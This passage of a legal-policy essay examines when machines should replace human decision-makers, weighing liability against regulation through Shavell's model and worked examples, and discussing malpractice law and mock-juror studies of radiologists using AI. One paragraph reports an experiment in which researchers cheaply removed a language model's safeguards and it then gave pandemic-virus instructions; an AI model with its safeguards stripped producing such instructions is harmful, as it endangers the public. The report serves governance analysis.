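Cox illustrates her argument about explanation with an imaginary judge. A bystander hacks a runaway driverless car and steers it away from a crowd and into a cyclist, who sues. The judge is torn between a legal theory that would compensate the cyclist, because the bystander used him as a means of saving others, and one that gives the bystander a complete defence. The judge finds the theories equally plausible, and a mistake either way would be equally serious, so tossing a coin is a rational way to choose. But an opinion that admitted to the coin toss would be wrong under both theories, because each holds that the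 law gives a clear answer. The judge therefore writes up the winning theory and leaves out the coin toss. Cox concludes that even conscientious judges often cannot give the aligned explanation that critics demand of machines.

This argument is strongest in hard cases. A benefits clerk who refuses a claim because the applicant earns too much is normally giving the real reason. Even when written reasons don't show what moved the judge, the losing party can still challenge them on appeal. But a human doesn't have to write them, because language models can now produce reasons for a higher court to test.

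Cox then challenges the "better decision" reply. Anyone building a conventional automated judge has to choose a theory of what judges should do, and the obvious choice is the most plausible one. Suppose the designers are 90% confident in a theory under which the defendant should win and a ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake, with a severity of 1. They give a 10% chance to a rival theory under which a ruling for the defendant is a grave wrong, with a severity of 20.

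**Expected cost of ruling for the plaintiff = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9**

**Expected cost of ruling for the defendant = 0.1 × 20 = 2**

With these invented numbers, a machine that follows the favoured theory rules for the defendant every time, even though the stakes favour the plaintiff. It can also go wrong when the favoured theory permits either result and the rival permits only one, because it has no basis for choosing the safe result, which both permit. Cox acknowledges that the calculation is not always possible, because rival theories may share no scale for comparing a cost of 1 with a cost of 20.

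Cox instead asks how much to decide at once. A driverless car needs rules set in advance, since a crash leaves no time to deliberate, and human drivers also rely on rules such as not swerving for squirrels. Courts exist partly to confront hard cases, which may favour deciding them one at a time. Cox offers no method for choosing between the two approaches. She also doubts that Huq's exception for ethical decisions is secure now that language models can imitate moral reasoning. She sees promise in systems that treat their own objectives as uncertain and ask people for guidance.

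Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford professor of employment law, is more sceptical of the right itself. His *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) reviews the right's aims, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He would instead protect human agency by involving people before, after and above the "loop", the point at which a system decides an individual case. In the Oxford Law Faculty's *The algorithmic boss*, he explains that a person inside the loop does not necessarily protect anyone from bias or error.

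Adams-Prassl's proposals for workplaces show what acting before the loop involves. In *Regulating AI at Work*, he (2026) would prohibit some kinds of worker monitoring in specific contexts, limit the legal grounds on which managers' software may process data, and require an explicit test of proportionality. These rules go further than requiring better software. Even if software recorded every break a warehouse worker takes without error, the employer might still have no legitimate reason to collect the record.

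### A scan, a sentence and an organ

The question of whether a scan shows a fracture has a correct answer, which later examinations can usually reveal. The patient may know something useful, such as an old injury that explains a shadow, but a clinic can give that fact to the software. The patient has no further claim to a human reader, so the choice between a human reader and software should depend on accuracy, once somebody has decided how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed fracture. For treatment, however, two patients with the same tumour and prospects may reasonably choose differently between surgery and waiting, and a more accurate reading does not entitle anyone to choose for them.

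**Sentencing an offender.** A sentence combines facts, a forecast and a judgement of blame. A machine may forecast reoffending better than a judge, but the forecast does not establish how far future risk should lengthen a punishment for a past act. Huq illustrates a related distinction with a laptop that shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue, while a friend who looks at it has evidence that depends on what the screen actually shows. Statistical evidence like the owner's is good enough for predictions, but punishing people on that basis weakens deterrence, because someone in a high-risk group could be punished whatever they did. Huq doubts that this supports a general right to a human decision, since most government uses of machine learning are predictions. The distinction still matters in sentencing, which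 is partly an assignment of blame. The offender also has reasons to offer that no list can fully anticipate, which favours a judge who can hear them and who treats the forecast as decision support.

**Ranking patients for an organ.** Suppose one patient will die within a month without a new liver and would gain four years from a transplant. Another can safely wait six months but may never get a second offer, and would gain twelve years. Doctors and ethicists could accept all these forecasts and still disagree about who should come first, because some would rescue the sickest and others would save the most years of life, so better prediction cannot end the disagreement. But once someone with authority has chosen the rule, applying it is largely a question of accuracy, and a doctor who bends it for a favoured patient takes the organ from someone else. People are needed most to write the rule,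 and afterwards to correct wrong data and revise the rule.

### Sorting decisions

The cases suggest a way to sort decisions, which works best after splitting a task into its parts.

| Kind of decision | How to recognise it | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy settles it | People would agree on the right answer once they knew the facts, and the person affected has no further claim | Locating bad pipes, reading a scan for a fracture | Choose whichever option has the lower expected loss |
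| Accuracy counts among other things | Facts or forecasts matter, but the person affected can offer reasons or ask for an exception | Sentencing, stopping a benefit for suspected fraud | Use the machine's forecast, and give the final decision to someone who can hear the reply |
| The dispute is about values | People who accept the same facts and forecasts still disagree | Whom an organ list should favour, how many false alarms are worth one miss | Settle the rule first, then compare who applies it better |

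The last row is worth checking first, because another accuracy study will not help two sides who would still disagree after seeing a perfect forecast. A decision can also move between rows. For example, a benefits agency with a broad duty to relieve hardship must weigh each claimant's circumstances, but if the legislature replaces that duty with a fixed income limit, most of the work becomes checking figures.

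### Who may settle a dispute about values

Technical skill does not give anyone the authority to choose between saving the sickest patient and saving the most years of life. Some researchers have instead asked the public about moral choices like this. Cox describes the Moral Machine, an online game that collected people's views on whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A survey like this can inform a decision, but its players do not represent anyone else and are not accountable for the result.

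The legislature has the best claim to make a rule that binds everyone, because its members answer to the people who will live under the rule, and those who lose the vote can campaign to reverse it. It can leave the details to a regulator if it states the aim and the regulator publishes the trade-offs it adopts. Telling an organ-allocation body to "maximise benefit" gives it very little guidance, because people disagree about what counts as a benefit.

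Courts have two narrower roles. They decide the questions of value that a statute leaves open in a particular case, and where a constitution allows it, they can stop a legislature from sacrificing some people for the sake of others. Huq cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that permitted shooting down hijacked aircraft in certain circumstances. It held that the law treated people as objects, a conclusion that did not depend on how accurately anyone could count the lives at stake.

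The market can settle a question of value when the person who chooses also bears the consequences. A patient who pays for a human to reread a scan is entitled to that preference, even if the second reading adds nothing. But a patient can't buy a place on an organ waiting list without pushing another patient down it.

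## Choosing between courts, regulators and the market

Once a legislature has settled what counts as a good decision, someone still has to make sure that the machines in use meet that standard. Safety rules, the threat of lawsuits and the fear of losing customers can each push firms to meet it. Which works best depends on the risk. Economists have set out fairly precisely what determines the choice between lawsuits and safety rules.

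### Four factors

The standard account is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (working paper 1983, journal article 1984). It compares lawsuits with safety rules on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

The case for liability is stronger when a firm understands its own risks better than an official could. A homeowner knows more than any agency about whether a particular tree might fall on the neighbour's garage. But an agency can learn how to pasteurise milk and write one set of instructions for every dairy. AI has risks of both kinds. A hospital knows that its scanners are old or its patients unusual, while a regulator that collects reports from 200 hospitals may notice a fault that each of them sees only twice a year. Developers know most about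 how they built and tested a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that full information about their risk management is not public. A legislature can narrow that gap by requiring developers to disclose this information.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that prevention alone is not enough, because even sophisticated rules cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once people use a system. This is a good reason to let victims sue, but a weaker reason to expect lawsuits to make AI safer, because a firm cannot guard against harms it does not foresee. The prospect of paying damages does, however, give firms a reason to look for such harms.

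A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so a company with $1 million has little more reason to prevent a $50 million loss than a $1 million one. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem particularly acute in AI legal services, which often come from young companies with limited funds. Large developers can face the same problem, because their models may serve millions of people and do correspondingly more harm. Insurance can help, but according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers influence safety only as far as the law makes their customers liable.

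Victims may not sue if they cannot trace the harm, if it appears years later, or if each person's loss is too small to justify a lawyer's fee. With AI, the blame may lie with the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it or the person who used it. A rejected job applicant may not even know that software read the application. People who use AI legal services because they cannot afford a lawyer would need one to sue the provider, whose contract probably limits what they could recover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* surveys reforms, some of which would have courts presume that an AI system was defective unless its developer proved otherwise. That would help people who suspect an AI system harmed them, but not people who never learn that one was involved.

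The last factor is the cost of running each system. Courts spend money on a risk only after it has caused harm, whereas a regulator has to check compliance even if no harm would have occurred. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) makes this point about companies that modify someone else's model, and adds that waiting for actual harm reduces the danger of regulating speculative risks. The courts' cost advantage shrinks when harm is common. Trying 100,000 small claims about the same faulty credit score would cost far more than making the lender correct it.

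### A precaution that only half the firms need

In an invented example, a hundred firms run online clinics that use software to renew prescriptions. Each could pay a pharmacist $6,000 a year to check a sample of the renewals, which would remove a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an accident. Half the firms are high-risk because they treat many frail patients. An accident at one of these firms would do $1 million of harm, so the check prevents $10,000 of expected harm a year. The other firms treat healthier patients, and an accident would do $200,000 of harm, so the check prevents only $2,000. Society therefore gains $4,000 a year when a high-risk firm pays for the check and loses $4,000 when a low-risk firm does.

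Suppose a firm must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, and every victim sues. A high-risk firm will spend $6,000 on a precaution that reduces its expected damages by $10,000. A low-risk firm won't, because the same precaution would reduce its expected damages by only $2,000. Firms therefore take the precaution only when it prevents more harm than it costs, and society gains $200,000 a year.

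If only half the victims sue, the check saves a high-risk firm $5,000 in expected damages, which is too little for any firm to pay for it. A regulator could make all 100 firms pay. But if it cannot tell which firms are high-risk, the $200,000 gained at those firms is offset by the $200,000 wasted at the others, so the mandate has no net benefit.

The table starts from that deadlock and changes one number at a time. It shows society's yearly gain compared with having no checks.

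| What changes | Liability alone | Mandate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: half the victims sue | $0 | $0 |
| 70% of victims sue | $200,000 | $0 |
| 75 of the 100 firms are high-risk | $0 | $200,000 |
| The check costs $5,500 | $0 | $50,000 |
| The check costs $4,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| The regulator can identify the high-risk firms, at a cost of $1,000 for each of the 100 firms | $0 | $100,000 |

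Liability leads high-risk firms to pay for the check here only if more than 60% of victims sue, because below that level the check costs them more than it saves. The mandate works better when more firms need the check or when the regulator can exempt those that don't. A cheaper check improves both approaches, and at $4,000 it is worthwhile for high-risk firms even if they expect only half of victims to sue.

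A firm that cannot pay full damages has the same weak incentive to check as one that only some victims sue. Even if every victim sues, a high-risk firm with only $500,000 stands to lose an expected $5,000, so it skips the check. A firm that wrongly believes the chance of an accident is 1 in 200 also skips it. Doubling the damages would restore the incentive where half the victims do not sue, but it would make no difference to a firm that already could not pay. A firm that misjudges its risk needs better information.

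In the same example, the two systems also cost different amounts to run. If every victim sues and the high-risk firms take the precaution, only the low-risk firms still have accidents, about one every two years between them. At $50,000 a lawsuit, litigation would cost about $25,000 a year. Inspecting all 100 firms once a year, at $1,000 a visit, would cost $100,000 a year.

### Why using both is generally best

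The example makes the precaution all or nothing, but most firms can choose how much care to take. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, treats care as an amount of spending, *x*. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as spending rises, and an accident does harm *h*, which varies from firm to firm. Society wants each firm to minimise the first of these costs, but a firm that faces only liability minimises the second:

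**Cost to society = x + p(x) × h**

**Cost to the firm = x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)**

Here *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is what the firm owns. If every victim sues and the firm can always pay, the two formulas are identical and liability alone produces the right amount of care. Otherwise, firms generally take too little care, although more dangerous firms still take more than less dangerous ones until the harm exceeds what they own. A regulator that cannot observe *h* has to set one standard for every firm. Its best choice is the level that suits a firm of average risk, which is too strict for some firms and too lax for others.

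When regulation and liability are combined, the regulator sets a minimum level of care for every firm, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without lawsuits. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm, and the best standard under regulation alone requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

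| Firm's assets and chance of a lawsuit | Better method if used alone | Best standard under joint use | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the first two rows, combining liability and regulation works better than using either alone. The regulatory standard affects only the least dangerous firms, because the rest already spend more than it requires for fear of lawsuits. In the last row, that fear is too weak to push any firm above the minimum, so liability adds nothing to regulation. Combining the two is best when lawsuits give firms a substantial but incomplete incentive, which is probably true of much commercial AI.

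The same logic applies to the online clinics. Suppose 70% of victims sue, and a basic check of the software's settings costs $1,000 and prevents a separate $1,300 of expected harm at every firm. Under liability alone, the high-risk firms pay for the pharmacist, but no firm pays for the basic check because it would save only $910 in damages. Requiring the basic check and leaving the pharmacist to liability produces a gain of $230,000, while requiring both checks produces only $30,000.

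Like Shavell's formal model, this calculation leaves out the cost of enforcement. The basic check gains society only $300 per firm, so the rule would not be worth having if inspecting each firm cost $400. Using regulation and liability together also assumes that firms can still be sued when they meet the standard. If regulatory approval protects them from lawsuits, the more dangerous firms lose their reason to do more than the minimum.

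### The dispute over the most capable systems

Recent writers disagree about how far to rely on liability for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that lawsuits are reasonably well suited to many harms that people will cause with AI, but have serious weaknesses as a way to govern how companies develop frontier models. Its criticism is aimed at proposals such as California's SB 1047, which it says could have made developers liable for negligence when customers misused a model to harm others, leaving judges and juries to decide what counted as reasonable care.

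Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, want regulators to oversee AI as a technology, including during research and development, with litigation in a supporting role. They describe an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a language model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The altered model then gave instructions for recreating a pandemic virus. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that getting the instructions is not the hardest part of making such a weapon. But liability fails on two of the four factors here, however well the courts work, because the person responsible could not pay for the damage of a pandemic and victims might never identify that person.

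*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* focuses on responding after harm occurs, because regulators cannot foresee enough. The two positions can be reconciled. When an unforeseen harm is modest and the company that caused it is solvent, a court can wait to see what happened and make the company pay. When the harm could exceed a company's assets, waiting is a bad plan even if the regulator knows little. The regulator may then do better to limit access or require testing than to write detailed rules about dangers it does not yet understand.

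### What the four factors leave out

Shavell assumes that regulators lack information but otherwise try to do what is best for society. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) compares legislatures, agencies and courts as they actually work. Scherer would leave value judgements to legislatures, including whether a machine should ever take over a police or military decision. But legislatures have limited legitimacy, because people vote for a candidate's views as a whole and seldom know the details of a bill. Legislators also lack time and expertise. After the 2012 elections, one party's campaign committee advised new members of the US Congress to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls.

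Agencies can hire specialists and investigate on their own initiative. But when a technology is new, the people who understand it may be the ones developing it, and companies can pay them more than an agency can. Experts on one generation of AI may also struggle to judge the next. Agencies can act before harm occurs, but they may still be slow. A US federal agency has to analyse a proposed rule, obtain approval from a central review office and invite public comment. By then, the product may have injured people or become obsolete. Scherer notes that an agency can still publish standards and information about risks without approving or banning anything.

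Courts are good at establishing what happened in one case and dividing blame among several companies. They are worse at judging a technology as a whole, because a trial concentrates on the person the technology injured, and the people it helped take no part. Scherer fears that this could discourage investment in useful but unfamiliar products.

Wealthy companies can influence legislatures and agencies by lobbying, and courts by paying for more lawyers, experts and investigation. Scherer declines to say which of the three is most affected, so the risk of capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is not by itself a reason to prefer the courts.

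Scherer's own proposal would have the legislature set the aims, a new agency certify AI systems, and courts allocate responsibility after harm. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, paying for harm even if they were not at fault. This gives companies a reason to submit to testing without banning uncertified systems. But it relies heavily on the agency, whose expertise Scherer himself doubts. Limiting liability also weakens the pressure on certified firms to exceed the minimum standard, and combining regulation with liability depends on that pressure.

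Courts also learn from one case to the next. Cuéllar (2019), then a justice of the California Supreme Court, argues in *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that society already regulates AI through the common law, the law that judges develop by deciding disputes. He calls it "a kind of first-draft regulatory framework". A concept such as reasonable care can apply to a machine that no legislator had imagined, and to a failure to use such a machine. Decades ago, an Arizona court had to decide whether a haulage company could owe punitive damages for not using information technology to stop its drivers working excessive hours.

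This works only if a court can find out how a decision was made. Cuéllar proposes judging decisions by what he calls relational non-arbitrariness: whether the decision has a defensible basis, whether the machine conveys to its user some of the complexity and competing values involved, and whether the people affected can go on to discuss the decision. He doubts that the Wisconsin Supreme Court met this ideal when it let a judge use a risk score at sentencing even though neither the judge nor the defendant could see how the score worked.

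*Acting with AI* (2026) shows how case-by-case learning might work when a person and an AI system carry out a task together. Courts would reconstruct who planned what. If the system worked much like an independent contractor, the developer would be liable. If both contributed, the division of fault would depend on whether the person could exercise meaningful judgement. The approach works best when there are good records of the planning, which a regulator can require companies to keep. It also needs cases that reach judgment, because other companies learn very little from a confidential settlement.

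Komesar compares institutions by who takes part in each, because the faults of any one institution are easy to list and the list can make any alternative look attractive. Suppose faulty software wrongly takes $300 from each of 20,000 benefit claimants. None of them will pay a lawyer $5,000 to recover $300, and none can choose another agency. They are also unlikely to lobby, whereas the company with a $2 million contract to supply the software has a strong incentive to. The courts would serve these claimants badly, but so might a regulator that meets the supplier every month and never hears from a claimant. The useful comparison is between realistic versions of each institution, such as a court that can hear all 20,000 claims together and a regulator with a duty to investigate complaints.

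### When a market answer suffices

A government can leave the choice to buyers when the person who bears the machine's errors chooses the machine, can judge its quality and can stop using it. A dictation program meets all three conditions. Its user sees the mistakes on the screen, bears the inconvenience and can switch to another program.

In these conditions, even liability may add little. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that such liability is hard to justify for a wide range of products, because companies that harm their customers lose sales and often have to meet safety regulations anyway. The argument is strongest where customers find out about the harm. It does not extend to people who are not customers, because their injuries do not reduce the company's sales unless its customers care about them.

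A product can meet two of the conditions and fail the third. Someone who uses AI to draft a will chooses the program and could easily have used another, but lacks the legal knowledge to judge the result. A mistake may emerge only after they die. Publishing independent test results could fix this without banning anything or waiting for a lawsuit. Having several providers also doesn't always give people a real choice. A borrower may be free to approach ten banks, but if all ten buy the same credit score, a mistake in it will affect every application.

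### Matching the decision to the institution

The table shows which institution each feature of a decision favours. When features favour different institutions, a severe harm that money cannot repair should usually outweigh the other features.

| Feature of the decision | Favours the market | Favours courts | Favours a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and spread of harm | Each user risks a small loss | The loss is worth a lawsuit and the firm can pay | The loss exceeds what the firm owns, or many people each lose too little to sue |
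| Visibility of error | The user notices quickly | The victim can find and prove the cause afterwards | The error shows up only across many cases |
| Who bears it | The person who chose the machine | An outsider who is able to sue | People who did not choose the machine and are unlikely to sue |
| Reversibility | The user can undo it | Money can largely make up for it | Nobody can undo it and money is a poor substitute |
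| Pace of change | Products change quickly and users can switch | New uses keep raising new questions | The risk is stable enough for a rule to stay useful |

Spam filters on personal email accounts should mostly be left to the market. Users see the junk that gets through, can search the spam folder for genuine messages, and can change their settings or provider. Spammers also change their methods too often for detailed rules to keep up. The main exception is the sender of a genuine message, who did not choose the filter and may not know that it blocked the message. This hardly matters if the message is an invitation to lunch. But if a benefits agency's filter discards claimants' appeals, the claimants have no choice of filter and may lose their income, so the market alone is not enough.

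Decisions about software that stops benefit payments belong mainly with regulators. Claimants notice at once when the money stops, but may not learn that software stopped it or that thousands of others have the same problem. They cannot take their claim to a competing agency. Back payment months later will not restore a home lost to rent arrears. These are reasons to impose safeguards in advance, such as testing the software on past cases and continuing payments until a person has considered the claimant's reply. If the software changes often, the regulator can set a maximum error rate and protections for claimants without prescribing the technical method.

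The agency can pay damages, but the money comes out of public funds, so the officials who chose the software may have less reason to be careful than a private firm would. The agency also saves money whenever the software stops a payment, so it should not be the only body that approves the software. The legislature can give that job to an independent regulator and still let claimants sue, since they may know of errors that the regulator's tests missed.

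## Leaving the question to lawsuits after harm

A court hearing a negligence claim decides whether somebody took less care than the law requires and whether that caused the claimant's loss, not whether machines should replace people. Suppose a patient's CT scan shows bleeding in the brain, but the radiologist reports it as normal and the patient suffers permanent damage. Her claim depends on what the radiologist did with software that can flag such bleeds.

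| What the radiologist did | What the court must decide | What the patient would try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on software that missed the bleed | Was it reasonable to use the machine? | Nobody had tested it on patients like her, or its mistake was obvious |
| Rejected the software's correct warning | Was it reasonable to ignore its output? | A competent radiologist would have looked again or ordered another scan |
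| Never ran the software | Was it reasonable to do without it? | Competent radiologists use it, or it is so cheap and useful that they should |

A hospital's managers may be negligent for not buying good software, even though a radiologist who has it may be right to reject one of its warnings. The patient must also show that the choice caused her harm. If the software would also have missed her bleed, the hospital's failure to use it did not harm her.

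No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a doctor must use AI or follow it. The closest guidance comes from cases about simpler devices.

### Radios on tugs and a test for glaucoma

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, then met a gale off New Jersey that sank the last barge in each tow. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds the evening before. Neither tug received it, because the only radios on board were the masters' private sets, which did not work.

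In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a tug owner's defence that it had done what most of the trade did. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, but a radio cost little, worked reliably if maintained, and gave warnings that a crew could get in no other way. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end say what care requires.

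The ruling is narrower than that sentence suggests. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so Hand did not have to overrule a settled custom. The evidence that a radio would have helped was also unusually good. Four other tows had sheltered after a milder forecast that morning, and the *Montrose*'s master admitted he would have done the same if he had heard the evening forecast. A patient who sues over unused AI could look for similar evidence by running the software on her stored scan, if the version on sale at the time still exists.

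In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found eye doctors negligent even though they had followed their profession's settled custom. They had treated Barbara Helling for years for trouble with contact lenses and first tested the pressure in her eyes in 1968, when she was 32. She had glaucoma and had already lost most of her sight. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The judges decided the question of negligence themselves instead of sending it to a jury. They reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively cheap, while the blindness it could prevent was permanent. Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought it came close to strict liability (liability without fault).

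Both courts compared the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. American lawyers often write this as an inequality, in which leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

**burden of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm**

English courts weigh similar factors, along with the social value of what the defendant was doing. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes these factors as a framework for judgement, not a formula.

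The prices here are invented, but if a glaucoma test cost $4, finding the one patient in 25,000 under 40 who has the disease would cost $100,000. If one healthy patient in 100 had a high reading and needed $200 of further tests, false alarms would add about $50,000. Saving a young woman's sight is probably worth more than $150,000, but the Washington court never did this calculation. It held that the one patient in 25,000 deserved the same protection as patients over 40. A court that reasons this way considers the claimant's blindness but may overlook what everyone else pays for tests they did not need.

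Under the same inequality, a hospital may need to have AI while a radiologist may still overrule it. Suppose software reduces missed bleeds from 4 in 1,000 scans to 3, and each miss does $1 million of harm. The software then prevents $1,000 of expected harm per scan. If it costs $30 per scan, including false alarms, doing without it looks unreasonable. Now suppose the software flags a scan that the radiologist has examined closely and believes to be normal, and a second scan costs $400. If the radiologist can reasonably put the chance of a bleed at 1 in 500, the expected harm is $2,000 and the patient should have the second scan. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected harm is $200, which is less than the cost of the scan, so the radiologist may reject the warning.

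### When doctors set their own standard

Judges rarely do this arithmetic for doctors. In most trades, following custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not bind the jury. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) explains that American courts traditionally let doctors' customary practice define the standard. Courts reasoned that lay jurors cannot judge medical methods and that doctors put their patients before profit. Peters cites a 2017 Wisconsin case for the view that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

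Under this rule, a radiologist who works without AI is safe from liability as long as most colleagues do the same. The first doctor to act on a machine's unusual advice takes the greater legal risk, even if the machine is usually right. Peters doubts that custom deserves so much trust. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces diabetes complications, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests.

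England has a similar rule with a safeguard. Since *Bolam* in 1957, doctors have escaped liability if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. *Bolitho*, in 1997, added that the opinion must have a logical basis. Berz notes that English judges have used this safeguard to question doctors who didn't use available diagnostic technology when a small risk of serious harm made it illogical not to.

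American doctrine has also changed. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. US courts often cite its restatements but do not have to follow them. Healthcare Perspectives' *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025) reports that the new standard measures a doctor against what comparable providers in a comparable situation regard as "competent". Jurors may still consider custom, but they can also find that a common practice falls short of this standard.

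Peters, who advised the drafters, considers the change less radical than it looks, because nearly half the states had already abandoned the custom-based standard. The restatement also doesn't go as far as *Helling*, which its commentary calls "anomalous". A patient normally still needs an expert to testify that competent doctors would have acted differently. As of March 2025, Healthcare Perspectives had found no reported opinion that examined the new text.

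The restatement's treatment of guidelines may matter most for AI. A doctor who follows an authoritative guideline can use it as evidence of proper care, but a patient cannot use a guideline to establish that a doctor broke the standard. If a college of radiologists recommended AI for every brain scan, the recommendation would protect radiologists who used AI but would not prove that the others were negligent. The jury must also consider the resources available, so a small rural hospital would have a better excuse for lacking the software than a large teaching hospital.

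### Whether a better machine becomes compulsory

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) predict in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that malpractice law will require machine diagnosis once machines are demonstrably better. Hospitals that rely on people would then lose cases whenever a machine would have got the diagnosis right. A doctor who overrode the machine would also take a serious legal risk, so in time hospitals would see little reason to pay for the doctor.

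Froomkin and colleagues fear that as demand for specialists falls, fewer people will train for the work, and fewer will be able to tell when the machine is wrong. If the software regularly mistakes a rare kind of stroke for migraine, doctors will treat those patients for migraine and record that diagnosis, and the next version of the software will learn from the records. Nobody will try the treatment that would have exposed the mistake. The danger grows if a second system chooses treatments based on the first one's diagnoses.

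They propose making meaningful participation by a doctor part of the standard of care. They admit this would be expensive, because hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor. Some patients could also be misdiagnosed if doctors overrule machines that are right. Keeping a smaller group of specialists to audit the machines might preserve enough skill at a lower cost, and the three authors see a need for researchers who do this. Changing the law would not remove all of the pressure, since hospitals would still want to save on salaries.

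The prediction depends on judges treating better average results as enough to create a duty to use AI. Berz, an Oxford legal scholar, argues that they should not. In her account, that duty arises only when the responsible institutions have validated and endorsed the system and doctors have enough information about how it was built and tested. A duty to rely on a particular result also requires a way to interpret it. Negligence depends on what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on, and a doctor cannot tell from an average whether the machine is right about a particular patient.

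Suppose a machine misses 5% of tumours overall and doctors miss 8%, but the machine misses 20% among patients with metal implants. A doctor who knows that a patient has an implant has good reason to distrust an all-clear from the machine, but the same figures support a duty to use it for everyone else. When trials show that a drug helps, doctors prescribe it even if nobody fully understands how it works, so software may not need to explain each result if testing has covered the relevant groups.

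Making the duty depend on endorsement would also let a hospital protect its doctors by never endorsing any software. The rule works only if patients can sue the hospital itself for failing to evaluate good software, much as the barge owners could sue the company that had not equipped its tugs.

### How jurors treat a doctor who disagrees

Researchers have no verdicts to study, so they have given invented cases to mock jurors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published one such experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and another who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The researchers randomly varied whether AI was involved, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants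 learned its error rates.

| What participants read about the missed brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI missed it too | 50% |
| AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |

Jurors have some grounds for punishing a radiologist who rejects a correct warning, because a warning is a reason to look again. But they know the warning was correct, which the radiologist didn't know at the time. If 19 out of 20 warnings are false, rejecting one after a careful look may be good practice. Bernstein suspects that people imagine AI "gets everything perfect", which would explain why learning the AI's error rates made participants more sympathetic to the radiologist.

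The order of work also affects whether people side with the patient. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand without AI, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The extra reading did not help this patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. It may help others, because radiologists judge more independently if they form a view before seeing the AI's result.

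A short written case is a poor substitute for a trial, where jurors hear rival experts and then deliberate together. The experiments are better evidence of what would worry a defence lawyer than of how often doctors would lose.

### The incentives for a cautious doctor

Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, model a doctor who receives an unexplained answer from a machine and wants only to avoid liability. They assume that a doctor who wrongly rejects the machine's answer bears all the blame, while one who wrongly accepts it shares the blame with the manufacturer or escapes it. In plain notation:

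**Expected cost of agreeing = (1 − *p*) × *s* × *L***

**Expected cost of disagreeing = *p* × *L***

Here *p* is the chance that the machine is right, *L* is the full damages, and *s* is the share the doctor pays when both are wrong. If *p* is 90%, *L* is $1 million and *s* is half, the doctor's expected damages are $50,000 for agreeing with the machine and $900,000 for disagreeing.

These numbers overstate the pressure on a doctor, who knows more than the machine's average accuracy. If the patient moved and blurred the scan, the doctor might put the chance that the machine is right at 5%. Agreeing would then cost $475,000 and disagreeing $50,000. The model fits best when the doctor is unsure, which is also when an independent opinion could be most useful to the patient.

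Doctors can respond to the risk of being sued by ordering another scan whenever the AI flags a problem. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that unnecessary tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and that everyone pays for them.

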